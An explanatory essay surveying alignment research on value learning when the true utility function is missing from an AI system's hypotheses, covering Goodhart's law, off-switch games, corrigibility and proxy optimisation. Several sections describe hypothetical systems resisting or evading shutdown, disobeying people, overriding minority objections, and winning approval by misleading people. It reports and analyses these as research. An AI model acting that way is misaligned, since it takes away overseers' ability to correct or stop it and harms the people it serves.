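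The same point holds in Armstrong's investment model when utility is the lowest, rather than the average, of the variables people care about. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 uncertain variables need a large investment to raise. The chance that people care about at least one of these 40 is almost 99 per cent, so the agent can no longer neglect them. It behaves almost as if people cared about all 1,005 variables.

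A steep loss can also make the agent reject the extreme plan in the table, but only on some scales. Suppose the extreme plan scores −1,000 on u₃ instead of 0. Its average falls to −120, and the agent rejects it. But if a designer then rescales u₃ to run from 0 to 100, like the other functions, −1,000 becomes 0 and 100 stays at 100. The modest plan now scores about 96 on u₃ and averages 67, while the extreme plan averages 80, so the agent chooses the extreme plan again. Armstrong's reply therefore requires a common scale that preserves the steep loss.

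Demski agreed that an agent needs some further assumption, but was reluctant to make one about resources. He suggested that candidate utility functions learned from the same data might agree enough that an agent would find it hard to satisfy some while badly failing others, though he admitted that this did not seem quite strong enough. Armstrong's model also gives the agent a complete list of the variables that might matter, which he acknowledged would be hard to produce.

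### Multiplying the scores or taking the lowest

An agent could avoid sacrificing u₃ by multiplying the scores, with the weights as exponents:

u₁^0.4 × u₂^0.4 × u₃^0.2

Doing nothing then scores 50, the modest plan 60 and the extreme plan 0. No gain on u₁ and u₂ can make up for a zero on u₃. Demski mentioned this rule to show that decision theory does not make the problem inevitable, and added that the rule probably has problems of its own.

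The product gives absolute protection only against a score of zero. If the extreme plan scored 8 on u₃, its product would be just over 60 and it would win. If a single mistaken candidate scored every plan at 0, every product would be 0, however small that candidate's weight. The zero point is also arbitrary. Adding 50 to every score on u₃ describes the same preferences, but the extreme plan's product becomes 87 and the modest plan's 68. Averages have the opposite weakness, since they depend on the scale of each function but not on its zero point.

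A more cautious agent could judge each plan by its lowest score on any candidate, which would also favour the modest plan. Armstrong argues in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) that this rule ignores trade-offs. Suppose a few variables out of a trillion trillion matter. The agent would refuse to risk harming any of them, whatever it could gain elsewhere. If one variable was already in a terrible state, the agent might give up almost everything else for a tiny chance of improving it. Armstrong thinks any good reason for caution is also information about what people value, so a designer should build it into the candidate functions and keep averaging.

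A commenter objected that this may not work against an opponent. Someone crossing a minefield should expect the enemy to have put the mines where they would do the most damage, so it makes sense to plan for the worst. A powerful search for high-scoring plans can resemble such an enemy, because it tends to find the plans whose scores under the candidate utility functions are most wrong.

Armstrong accepts in the same post that Goodhart's law will always be a problem if important variables are missing. If every candidate depends only on world GDP and human survival, no way of combining them will give the agent a reason to protect happiness.

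### Learning when every hypothesis is false

A missing truth also affects how the agent's weights change. The commuter's beliefs about her bus swung back and forth because neither of her hypotheses described the seasonal timetable, but beliefs can do this even when the evidence has no pattern. Suppose a coin is fair, and a learner considers only two hypotheses: that it lands heads 25 per cent of the time, or 75 per cent. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the second hypothesis by 3, and each tail multiplies them by 1/3. If the learner starts with even odds, then

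odds in favour of 75 per cent = 3^(heads − tails)

The difference between the number of heads and tails follows a random walk. It keeps returning to zero but eventually exceeds any limit in both directions, so the learner will become almost certain of each hypothesis infinitely often. After 100 tosses, there is a 76 per cent chance that the learner gives one hypothesis a weight of at least 98 per cent. After 10,000 tosses, the chance is about 98 per cent. More evidence makes the learner more confident, although both hypotheses are equally wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) describe the same effect in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, for a fair coin and two hypotheses that put the chance of heads at 20 and 80 per cent.

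The cafeteria customer might behave like this coin, taking cake on half his visits and fruit on the other half. A system whose only hypotheses were that he strongly prefers cake or that he strongly prefers fruit would become almost certain of one and later of the other. It could make an important decision for him while almost certain of either.

When one hypothesis is closer to the truth than the rest, learning may settle on it. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a coin whose true chance of heads is p and a hypothesis that gives heads a probability of q, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines it as

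D = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the divergence is about 0.05 for the 75 per cent hypothesis and 0.27 for the 25 per cent one. Heads will outnumber tails in the long run, so the learner becomes permanently confident that the figure is 75 per cent.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed for the general case that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses, which later writers describe as those closest to the truth. This set contains one hypothesis for the 60 per cent coin and both for the fair coin. Berk also gave an example showing that the posterior need not settle down within the set.

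"Closest" here means closest in predicting the evidence, which doesn't guarantee a good result when an agent optimises. Suppose the letting agency has two candidate functions for the flat-hunter, neither of them true. One ignores noise, and the other exaggerates how much she minds it. Most of the flats she has seen were quiet, so the first predicts her choices better, giving each choice a probability of 0.9, while the second gives it 0.8. After 100 choices, the evidence favours the first candidate by about 130,000 to one. If the program then searches the whole city for the flat that scores highest on this candidate, it may choose one above a nightclub, which the second candidate would have prevented.

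A learner can also take a very long time to reach the closest hypothesis, or never reach it. In one of Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, half the data points lay exactly on a flat line and the other half were scattered around it, but every hypothesis assumed the same amount of scatter everywhere. The flat line was the closest hypothesis, but the learner gave most of its weight to increasingly complicated models. With up to about 100 data points, its squared prediction error was roughly three times that of the flat line. Grünwald and van Ommen got much better results by making the learner respond less strongly to each piece of evidence. This would slow the swings in the fair-coin example but not stop them.

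An AI system may also influence the evidence it sees. If it decides that the cafeteria customer likes cake and puts cake at the front of the display, he may take cake more often. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) analyses learners whose actions affect their data. For such learners, the closest hypothesis depends on their past actions, and their behaviour need not stabilise.

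*Embedded World-Models*, which Demski wrote with Scott Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that even without realizability, a Bayesian learner never predicts much worse than any of its hypotheses. The probability it gives to a sequence of observations is at least the prior weight of a hypothesis multiplied by the probability that hypothesis gives to the sequence. If a hypothesis has a prior weight of one half, the learner's total log loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most one bit, however long the sequence. But this guarantee covers only predictions. Demski and Garrabrant warn that estimates of latent variables may still be bad, and a person's utility function is a latent variable. A system could predict her choices as well as its best candidate does and still be badly wrong about what she wants.

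### What it means to do well

We can call the coin learner wrong because the coin has a true frequency. A true utility function could serve as a similar standard even if the system's hypothesis space did not contain it. The flat-hunter's true function gives 0 to the flat over the nightclub and 8 to the one in the side street, so she loses 8 points through the program's mistake. If she had no true function, we could not calculate the loss this way.

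Suppose u₁, u₂ and u₃ in the table are equally good descriptions of one person, like the career and family functions of the woman with the job offers. Their weights are then not probabilities of being true, and the extreme plan's average of 80 doesn't estimate how good the plan is. We can still say the modest plan is better than doing nothing, because it scores higher on all three functions. But the extreme plan scores higher than the modest one on only some of the functions. If the only rule is that an agent should never choose a plan when another scores higher on every function, the agent may choose the extreme plan.

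Many people would want a stricter standard, perhaps that a plan must not be disastrous according to any reasonable description of the person. Someone would then have to decide which descriptions are reasonable and what counts as a disaster. Demski couldn't yet see how to frame the question in this situation, but he did not claim that a useful analysis was impossible.

Armstrong's account of uncertainty partly fits this picture. In the comments on his 2019 post, he called this uncertainty "fuzziness" and said it would remain even if we knew everything about the universe and human brains. Wei Dai, another alignment researcher, objected that the system might then waste enormous resources on values that people could have had but don't. Armstrong thought this known loss could be worth accepting to avoid a likely disaster from maximising a single wrong function.

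### Guarantees without a true hypothesis

Demski thinks calibration is a better response than Bayesian averaging to regressional Goodhart, a form of Goodhart's law. When an agent picks the highest of many imperfect estimates, it tends to pick one that is too high. Suppose the plans it scores above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner would notice this and lower those plans' scores to 0.5, so it might then choose a plan scored at 0.989.

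Calibration doesn't require any of the learner's hypotheses to be true. Whenever the coin learner is almost certain of the 75 per cent hypothesis, it predicts heads with a probability of about 75 per cent, but heads comes up only half the time. A calibrated learner would correct these predictions to 50 per cent, even though neither hypothesis gives that figure. Bayesian learning alone does not guarantee calibration. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) explains that, when the model is wrong, a range that a Bayesian calls 95 per cent certain may contain the right value much less than 95 per cent of the time. Demski gives logical induction as an example of a method with good calibration, and it does not have a fully satisfying Bayesian interpretation.

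Calibration guarantees only that systematic errors will eventually shrink, so it offers little protection against an extreme plan of a kind the agent has rarely or never tried. To become calibrated, the agent also needs to find out how good its past plans were. If people have no true utility function, it can compare its scores only with something observable, such as people's later judgements. It might then learn to predict those judgements very accurately and find plans that win approval by misleading people.

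Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed, limits how hard an agent optimises. The agent starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, ranks them by estimated utility and picks at random from the best few per cent. Suppose people might propose 10,000 equally likely plans, of which three would be disastrous. An agent that picks at random from the top 100 has at most a 3 per cent chance of disaster, even if its estimates put all three at the top. A maximiser would then certainly choose one of them. This limit holds even if no candidate utility function is true, provided that disasters are rare in the original distribution. One commenter objected that even the best 1 per cent of arrangements of the Earth's atoms would mostly be worthless. Demski replied that a quantilizer samples actions, such as commands to a robot's motors, not arrangements of atoms. He found it appealing that the method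 allows stronger optimisation as certainty about the utility function increases.

Vanessa Kosoy, in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), describes infra-Bayesianism as a theory for analysing learning systems when one cannot assume realizability.

### Better beliefs about the candidates

In 2023 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, examined when Bayesian reasoning does solve the problem. The *AISC team report* considers an agent that sees an imperfect score for each plan. Even if the scores are right on average, the plan with the highest score will usually turn out worse than its score. An agent with ideal beliefs about the errors would correct for this, so its estimate for the plan it chose would be right on average.

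To see how the correction works, suppose the true values of plans follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each score adds a normally distributed error with variance v. The expected true value of a plan is then its score divided by 1 + v. A familiar plan with a score of 3 and an error variance of 0.25 has an expected value of 2.4. An unfamiliar plan with a score of 10 and an error variance of 9 has an expected value of 1, so the agent should choose the familiar plan. If it wrongly assumes that the unfamiliar plan's error variance is also 0.25, it will expect a value of 8 from that plan and choose it instead.

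The team concluded that Bayesian reasoning can overcome Goodhart's law, but that the problem returns if the agent's beliefs are wrong. The agent's actual beliefs are a proxy for the ideal ones, and it is optimising that proxy. If the agent also had beliefs about how reliable its beliefs are, the same problem would apply to those added beliefs. The team's best guess was that the prior would have to contain everything the designers know about where a score might stop tracking real value, but they remained confused about what would make a prior correct.

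Armstrong had already asked how much a small piece of such knowledge could achieve. In *All I know is Goodhart*, a factory's owner wants nails, but the agent's score V counts straight pieces of metal. Let U be the number of nails and W = U − V the error. If every possible error is as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel and the agent maximises V. Now suppose the agent also knows that maximising V would produce fewer nails than its default policy. Then W must fall by more than V rises when the agent switches from the default policy to maximising V. The possible errors that fit this no longer cancel, so the agent has a reason to do something other than maximise V.

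A commenter replied that the agent could find a very different policy that also scored very highly on V. Knowing that the error is bad under the first policy would tell the agent little about the error under the second, so it could still choose the second. Another commenter gave the example of a person whose utility is x + 2y but who has only noticed x. She starts with x = 2 and y = 10, a utility of 22. Raising x to 10 increases her utility to 30. But x and y draw on the same resources and cannot add up to more than 20, so raising x to 20 reduces y to 0 and her utility to 20. Even if she knew that she had missed exactly one variable, she could not tell when to stop raising x without also knowing how much the missing variable mattered and how many resources were left.

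## Robots whose hypothesis space lacks what people care about

Someone who cannot tell when to stop pursuing a goal can ask another person. An AI system could do the same by proposing its plan and letting people stop it. Whether it has any reason to ask depends on what its hypothesis space contains.

### A robot with an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice as a game between a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know its utility U for her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. She cannot write down her utility function, but she can tell whether this action is better for her than the robot doing nothing.

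Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20 to her.

| Robot's choice | If worth +10 | If worth −20 | Expected value | Expected value if −20 is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | −5 | 10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for her decision | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Waiting is best because she stops the action only when it would harm her. In general, if she always decides correctly,

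E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting and the right side is the value of the better alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse, and that it is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes. For this to hold, the robot has to treat her decision as evidence about U. If it thought the switch went off at random half the time, it would value waiting at −2.5 and switch itself off instead.

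The last column of the table describes a robot whose hypothesis space contains only the +10 case. It expects the same value from acting immediately as from asking first, so it acts if asking has even a slight downside. If the action is really worth −20, the human loses 20 without getting a chance to object.

People also make mistakes. If the person decides correctly 95 per cent of the time, the robot that considers both cases values waiting at 4.25, so it still waits. The other robot values waiting at 9.5 and acting at 10, so it acts. It thinks the only difference she can make is to stop something good by accident.

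Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed people who err more often when little is at stake. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that she lets the robot act, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises as the action gets better. A correction is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains by consulting someone whose decisions track U, and the second is what it would lose if her corrections were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the results to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

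Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants waits more often but proposes worse plans, and the loss is greater when it has more plans to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left misspecification to future work. They also noted that in their game the robot learns about U only from the person's decision. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself.

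### When the robot's program has a mistake in it

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how a programming error can remove a robot's incentive to obey. The robot can choose a safe plan worth 1 or a risky plan, which is equally likely to be harmless and worth 2 or harmful and worth −50. The person knows which, and the robot has to infer it from her instructions. Nine in ten robots have the right values. In the tenth, a sign error gives the harmful case a value of 54.

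The faulty robot takes the risky plan whatever she says, because it rates that plan above the safe one in both cases. One robot in twenty is faulty and faces the harmful case, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Even if every other robot earned the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, since the faulty robot values shutting down at 0 and carrying on at 2 or more.

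This robot considers both cases and gives each the correct prior probability, but its hypothesis space is wrong because the robot assigns the wrong utility to the harmful case. Carey points out that the earlier theorems assume the robot's posterior is correct, which it can't be here.

If designers instead hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown command, the person can ask for the safe plan and shut down any robot that starts the risky one. Working robots then earn 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will take a detour around the place where the command works if it can. A large reward for shutting down leads the working robots to shut down too, and the average falls to 0. In 2010 Armstrong proposed rewarding shutdown with exactly what the robot would have expected from carrying on. In Carey's version this works if the detour leaves the robot any worse off, but fails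 if the detour brings even a tiny gain, such as spare parts from the shutdown mechanism.

Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small, separate module that programmers can verify, and that it should work even if the reward function and the prior are wrong. The robot would also need some small reason to keep the module, but Carey does not show how to provide one under every kind of error.

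### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game is a simple case of an assistance game, in which an AI system tries to maximise a person's utility function without knowing what that function is. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Stuart Russell founded, hope that such systems will accept correction. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that such a system defers to people only while it can still learn from them, an objection known as "fully updated deference".

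Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with a system that considers three hypotheses about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch. Letting her press it would leave people to pursue what they really want, but the system does better by its own standards if it resists, finds out which of the three hypotheses fits people best, and then fills the world with red paperclips. Once it has learned all it can, it is in the same position as the robot that considers only the +10 case.

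Russell replied that this system is certain of something terrible only because its prior assigns zero probability to every other utility function. With a broad prior, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He added that observing is also an action, and people might object to it, for instance if the system was blocking a railway line while it observed. Unless the system was sure that observing was harmless, it would have reason to ask about that too.

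Yudkowsky answered that a system stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. It can foresee that moment and protect itself in advance. He expects that maximising the average of the remaining hypotheses would be disastrous under any learning rule anyone can now state. With a perfect rule, the system would do what people wanted, but they still couldn't correct it.

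According to Astral Codex Ten, the main disagreement is whether a system could end up with a wrong model of human utility that no evidence would correct. If the system's prior gives the true function some weight and the evidence can distinguish it from the others, the system stops deferring only when it no longer needs correction, and the objection is much weaker. Russell also considers a prior that omits the true function but includes one that differs from it by 0.1 per cent. If maximising that function gives people 99.9 per cent of the utility they could have had, he thinks they would still do far better than by their own efforts.

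That is true, but closeness in this sense depends on the result of maximising the function, whereas a system observes only how well the function predicts people's choices. The flat-hunter's case showed that a function can predict choices well and still be bad to maximise.

### Missing features and disobedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) used simulations to test how features missing from a robot's model affect its obedience. At each step, a simulated person ordered a robot to take one of ten actions. Each action's reward was a weighted sum of its ten features. The person knew the weights but sometimes gave a poor order. The robot estimated the weights from the person's orders and took the action with the highest estimated reward.

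When the robot knew all ten features, it eventually did better than a robot that always obeyed, because it could correct the human's mistakes. As it learned, it became less obedient, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. This is the result Russell would hope for from fully updated deference. When she made more errors, the robot gained more in the long run but took longer to learn.

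Removing features made the robot less obedient than it should have been, and it could perform worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still reached the best possible performance in the end. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

The flat-hunter's case suggests why. A program whose hypotheses leave out quiet might treat her refusal of the flat above the bar as a mistake and book it anyway. A program whose hypotheses also included quiet, ceiling height and the colour of the door would have more ways to explain her refusal.

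Milli and colleagues also designed a test for missing features. Their robot used the weights that made the person's past orders most probable. They proved that such a robot will follow the person's first order if some set of weights makes that order the best one. They therefore had the robot obey ten orders and check whether it would have followed each one if it had received no others. If it would have refused too many, it classified features as missing and always obeyed from then on. With this test, the robot did better than before when features were missing and equally well when none were.

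Carey found a case where the test fails. A robot's program treats two different actions as the same one, and the person always orders the better of the two. The robot predicts every order perfectly, passes the test, and then always takes the worse action. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will never obey a command to shut down.

The robot in the simulations behaved identically even if it misjudged how often the person made mistakes, as long as her mistakes followed the Boltzmann pattern. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) studied mistakes that follow other patterns and worked out how far behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before a system infers the wrong reward function.

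### Robot arms that notice a bad explanation

Physical experiments followed the simulations. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied a robot arm that carries a cup and learns from people who push it. Suppose a woman pushes the arm away from her body, but the robot represents only its distance from the table. Her push also lowers the arm a little, so the robot infers that she wants the cup nearer the table. A robot with many candidate weights would make the same mistake, because it picks the candidate that fits best without checking whether that candidate fits well.

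The remedy was to look at how much effort the push took. If she had wanted to lower the arm, she could have pushed straight down and achieved the same change more easily. The robot estimates how efficient her push was by

β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where u is her push, u* is the smallest push that would have produced the same change in the features the robot knows about, and k is the number of dimensions in which she can push. A low β suggests that she had something else in mind, and the robot then learns little or nothing from the push.

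Twelve people each corrected the arm on four household tasks, using this method and the usual one without knowing how either worked. The robot's hypothesis space included the feature they had to correct in two of the tasks but lacked it, as with the angle of the cup, in the other two. When the feature was missing, the new method brought the arm's path significantly closer to the right one than the usual method did (p = 0.001), but the methods did not differ significantly when the feature was included. The participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method.

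*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applied the group's idea to demonstrations. Twelve people guided a robot arm as it moved a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's hypotheses included its distance from a laptop but not its distance from the person. When people steered the arm around the laptop, the robot was confident of the right explanation in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept the coffee away from their clothes, the robot had little confidence in any explanation, which was the correct response.

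The method failed when the arm started from a different place. Some of the paths that avoided the person now avoided the laptop as well, and each of these made the robot confident that people cared about the laptop. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence, because other paths did not avoid the laptop. The robot also could not clearly recognise a preference that was in its hypothesis space when it had only a single demonstration. People who wanted the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, whereas the best path under the robot's model lowered it at once. The robot did clearly recognise this preference from all 12 demonstrations.

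Low confidence can therefore mean that a feature is missing or that a person is clumsy. Bobu and colleagues add that a richer hypothesis space makes missing features harder to detect, since some hypothesis will explain almost any single input. This complicates Milli and colleagues' advice to include surplus features, which make a robot more likely to obey but less likely to detect what it still lacks. A robot that does detect a missing feature avoids learning the wrong lesson, but it still doesn't learn that the woman wanted the cup away from her body.

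### What happens to an omitted feature

These experiments used small sets of features and simple tasks. In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a general result about strong optimisation. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth restates their model and criticises the conclusions they drew from it.

In the model, a state of the world is a list of features, and each feature has a lowest possible value. Increasing any feature uses more resources, which are limited. True utility depends on all the features, but the system maximises a proxy that depends on only some of them and rises with each of those. Utility, the proxy and resource use all change continuously with the features.

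According to the theorem, if the system reaches a state where the proxy is as high as possible, every omitted feature is at its lowest value. This follows because, if an omitted feature were above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and free some resources without affecting the proxy. It could then raise the proxy's value by spending those resources on a feature in the proxy, so the proxy was not yet at its maximum.

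Neth illustrates this with two features, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below 0, and together they must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x. The best possible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximising the proxy leads to about 4.25 happiness and no beauty. If the world starts with 3 of each, true utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts with 2 of each, true utility rises from 4 to 4.25, even though beauty falls from 2 to 0.

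Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used a condition called compactness to show that maximising a proxy eventually does serious harm. The condition is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set when we ignore the features' lower limits. Under this condition, maximising the proxy makes true utility arbitrarily low, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough. In the example, if beauty could fall to −10, maximising happiness would bring true utility down to about −5.7.

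Neth objects that compactness is too weak, because real features may not be able to fall that far. When the world starts with 2 of each, compactness holds but maximising the proxy does no harm overall. He also thinks it is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value. We could squeeze true utility into the range from 0 to 1 without changing how it ranks the states. Compactness would then fail, but the system would make the same choices, which would rank just as low.

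He proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal balance: every state that is best overall has some omitted feature above its minimum.
- Actual balance: some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and any possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

Under minimal balance, maximising the proxy never leads to the best state. Under actual balance, maximising it eventually leaves people worse off than if the system had done nothing. Actual balance holds if the world starts with 3 units of happiness and 3 of beauty, but not if it starts with 2 of each.

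These conditions assume much less about a true utility function than the designs for value learning do. Minimal balance needs only a best state, and actual balance needs only a ranking, which can have gaps. Actual balance could therefore apply to the woman with the job offers. If she would rather keep her present life than take any job that left her no time for her family, a system that ignored her family would eventually harm her, even though no single function describes her preferences. We could at least say that the system had done badly, which partly answers Demski's worry that without a true function we could not say how well a system was doing.

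The results concern the long run. They don't establish how quickly a proxy fails, and a system that optimises weakly may stop before its proxy fails. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as the system proceeds, so that it always includes the features that currently matter most and least, while holding the other features fixed. Neth replies that a designer who could measure all this would hardly need a proxy. He prefers to switch the system off when things start to get worse, which requires people to notice in time and the system to let them switch it off.

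### Larger spaces and features in people's heads

Researchers have since worked with much larger hypothesis spaces. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues presented AssistanceZero, a method for playing assistance games, and tested it in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A neural network predicts the person's actions and rewards, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan. In a study with human players, the assistant reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building. But every goal was a structure to build, so the space left out goals such as a player's wish to lay the roof herself.

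A different approach is to model what people believe they are seeing. In one early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because the hand looked as though it was holding the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that a system should treat such approval as approval of what the person thought had happened.

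They assume that a person evaluates events by their features, giving each feature ω a weight R(ω). If λ(ω) is how strongly a feature is really present, and ε(ω) is how strongly she believes it is present, then

true value = Σ λ(ω) · R(ω)

her feedback = Σ ε(ω) · R(ω)

A system can work out the weights from her feedback if it has an accurate model of her beliefs. Suppose she scores a video at 10 when she thinks the hand grasped the ball, and at 4 when she thinks it also scratched the table. Grasping then has a weight of 10 and scratching a weight of −6. If no video ever made her think of scratches, the system could not work out the weight of scratching from her feedback. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if her beliefs about the videos vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

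Nobody can list the features in a person's head, so the paper relaxes the requirement. A system's model "covers" a person's model if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that her model allows. This holds if a linear map translates the system's features into hers and agrees with her beliefs about what she observes. For example, she may think in terms of tidiness, while the system has separate features for a clear floor and a made bed. If her tidiness is a weighted sum of the two, the system can represent her values without having a tidiness feature. A system with only a tidiness feature could not represent the values of someone who cared about the floor but not the bed.

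Covering is a weaker requirement than Demski's explicit representation. A model with more features is more likely to cover a person's features, but it also has more weights to determine, so the system needs feedback on a wider variety of situations. Lang and Forré suggest building the model from the internal representations of large AI models, because researchers have found linear maps from these representations to concepts that people can interpret. The proposal is theoretical, and its guarantees depend on an accurate translation from representations to concepts. It also assumes that each person has one fixed set of weights. If a person's prices and choices imply different weights, there is no single set to find, even if the model covers all her features.

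## An ensemble of models in which each one can veto a plan

A system might not need a complete account of a person's values if it only had to avoid the plans she would refuse. A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* made this argument in reply to Demski's two doubts, saying that the ensemble (the set of models the system consults) need not contain her actual preferences as long as some model in it vetoes whatever those preferences would veto. Demski answered that formalising an argument like this seemed possible and interesting.

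### The scheme behind the remark

The commenter had in mind a system that starts with a broad prior over utility functions, which should include the true one. It asks its overseer whichever question should be most informative, and uses each answer to narrow the set. It stops when no question can distinguish between the remaining functions, or when the same action is best under all of them in the situations it will soon face. If something unforeseen happens, the functions will probably favor different actions again, and the system will go back to asking questions.

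The commenter expected such a system to prefer familiar plans, because disagreement about an unfamiliar one gives it a reason to ask first.

The true function might still be missing from the net. For that case, the commenter imagined looking after a pet alien that can communicate only a little about what it likes. You have an unusual idea for its care, and every hypothesis you have considered predicts that the alien will be delighted. Before trying the idea, you could look for a new hypothesis that fits everything you have seen but predicts the idea will kill the alien. The commenter thought that if such a hypothesis existed and was correct, a carer who failed to find it was probably not very intelligent.

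This method produces an objection to the plan at hand, so the system doesn't have to rely on an existing list containing one. But for almost any new plan, some hypothesis that fits past evidence implies that the plan is bad. For example, the alien might be fatally allergic to the one fruit it has never been offered. The carer has to decide which of these invented hypotheses to take seriously, and that judgement acts as a prior.

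The commenter was also happy to add a separate backup that vetoes any action unlike those the system has learned about. The commenter based this idea on safety-critical software, such as the space shuttle's, which may compute the same thing in several ways so that one faulty part does less harm.

### How an average outvotes an objection

Demski's main answer was that if one model gives a plan a very low score, the others can outvote it, as u₁ and u₂ outvoted u₃ on the extreme plan.

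Even if the system can ask questions, a model's objection is not a veto. Finding out whether u₃ was true was worth 12 points when u₃ had a weight of 0.2, but it would be worth only 0.6 at a weight of 0.01. If asking lowers the score by one point, the system will carry out the extreme plan without asking at that lower weight.

The commenter suggested a more conservative rule that forbids any plan with at least a 5 per cent chance of falling below some level of utility. This rule blocks the extreme plan when u₃ has a weight of 0.2 and allows it when the weight is 0.04. The commenter found the rule inelegant because someone has to choose the 5 per cent and the level of utility. The rule also depends on the weights being roughly right, which is doubtful if none of the models is true.

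Under a strict veto the weights don't matter, so u₃ blocks the extreme plan even if its weight is one in a billion. The veto the commenter mentions is therefore a different decision rule from the rest of the scheme, which maximises an average. Demski acknowledged that a search for the highest average might happen to find a plan that every model rates as an improvement. But the search doesn't aim for such a plan, and he thought designers could build a system that does.

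Averaging can override a minority of people as well as a minority of models. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute discusses a method that Noothigattu and colleagues proposed in 2018, using answers from the Moral Machine experiment. The experiment asked people around the world whom a driverless car should sacrifice in an unavoidable accident, for example its passengers or some pedestrians. The method estimates a utility model for each person and averages the models' parameters. The institute considers a population with a majority and a minority, each with its own shared preferences. If 80 per cent of people give sparing the pedestrians a weight of +1 and 20 per cent give it −1, the average is +0.6. A car that used this average would spare the pedestrians every time, as it would if the minority did not exist.

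### The coverage condition

The commenter's remark is easy to state precisely. Let H be the set of plans a person would veto, and let V₁ to Vₙ be the sets of plans that the n models veto. The system may carry out a plan only if no model vetoes it. The coverage condition is

H ⊆ V₁ ∪ V₂ ∪ … ∪ Vₙ

so that for every plan she would veto, at least one model vetoes it too. When this holds, no plan that passes is one she would veto. The proof is that a plan that passes lies outside every Vᵢ, and so outside their union, and so outside H.

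No weaker condition would give the same guarantee. If coverage fails, nothing prevents the system from choosing a plan that she would veto but no model does. But a designer can ignore plans that the system cannot propose or carry out.

The person in the next table matches none of the three candidates, on any scale. She and the models each veto any plan they score below doing nothing.

| Plan | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Person | Result |
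|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | Default |
| Modest plan | 60 | 60 | 60 | 70 | Passes |
| Extreme plan | 100 | 100 | 0 | 5 | u₃ vetoes it |
| Novel plan | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 | Passes |

The veto from u₃ protects her from the extreme plan, even though u₃ misestimates how much she likes the modest one. But nothing protects her from the novel plan, because all three models give it good scores and none vetoes it. A system that then picks the highest average will choose it over the modest plan. Demski warned of this kind of case. He would trust an unfamiliar plan's scores less because the plan is unfamiliar, even when it scores better on every plausible hypothesis.

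Coverage is a weaker requirement than realizability. It holds automatically if one of the candidates is the person's true utility function and applies the same standard for a veto as she does. But a model can also correctly veto a plan without being true, as the extreme plan shows, and different models can cover different parts of H. One might block plans that would waste her savings and another might block plans that would endanger her health, even if neither describes her preferences as a whole.

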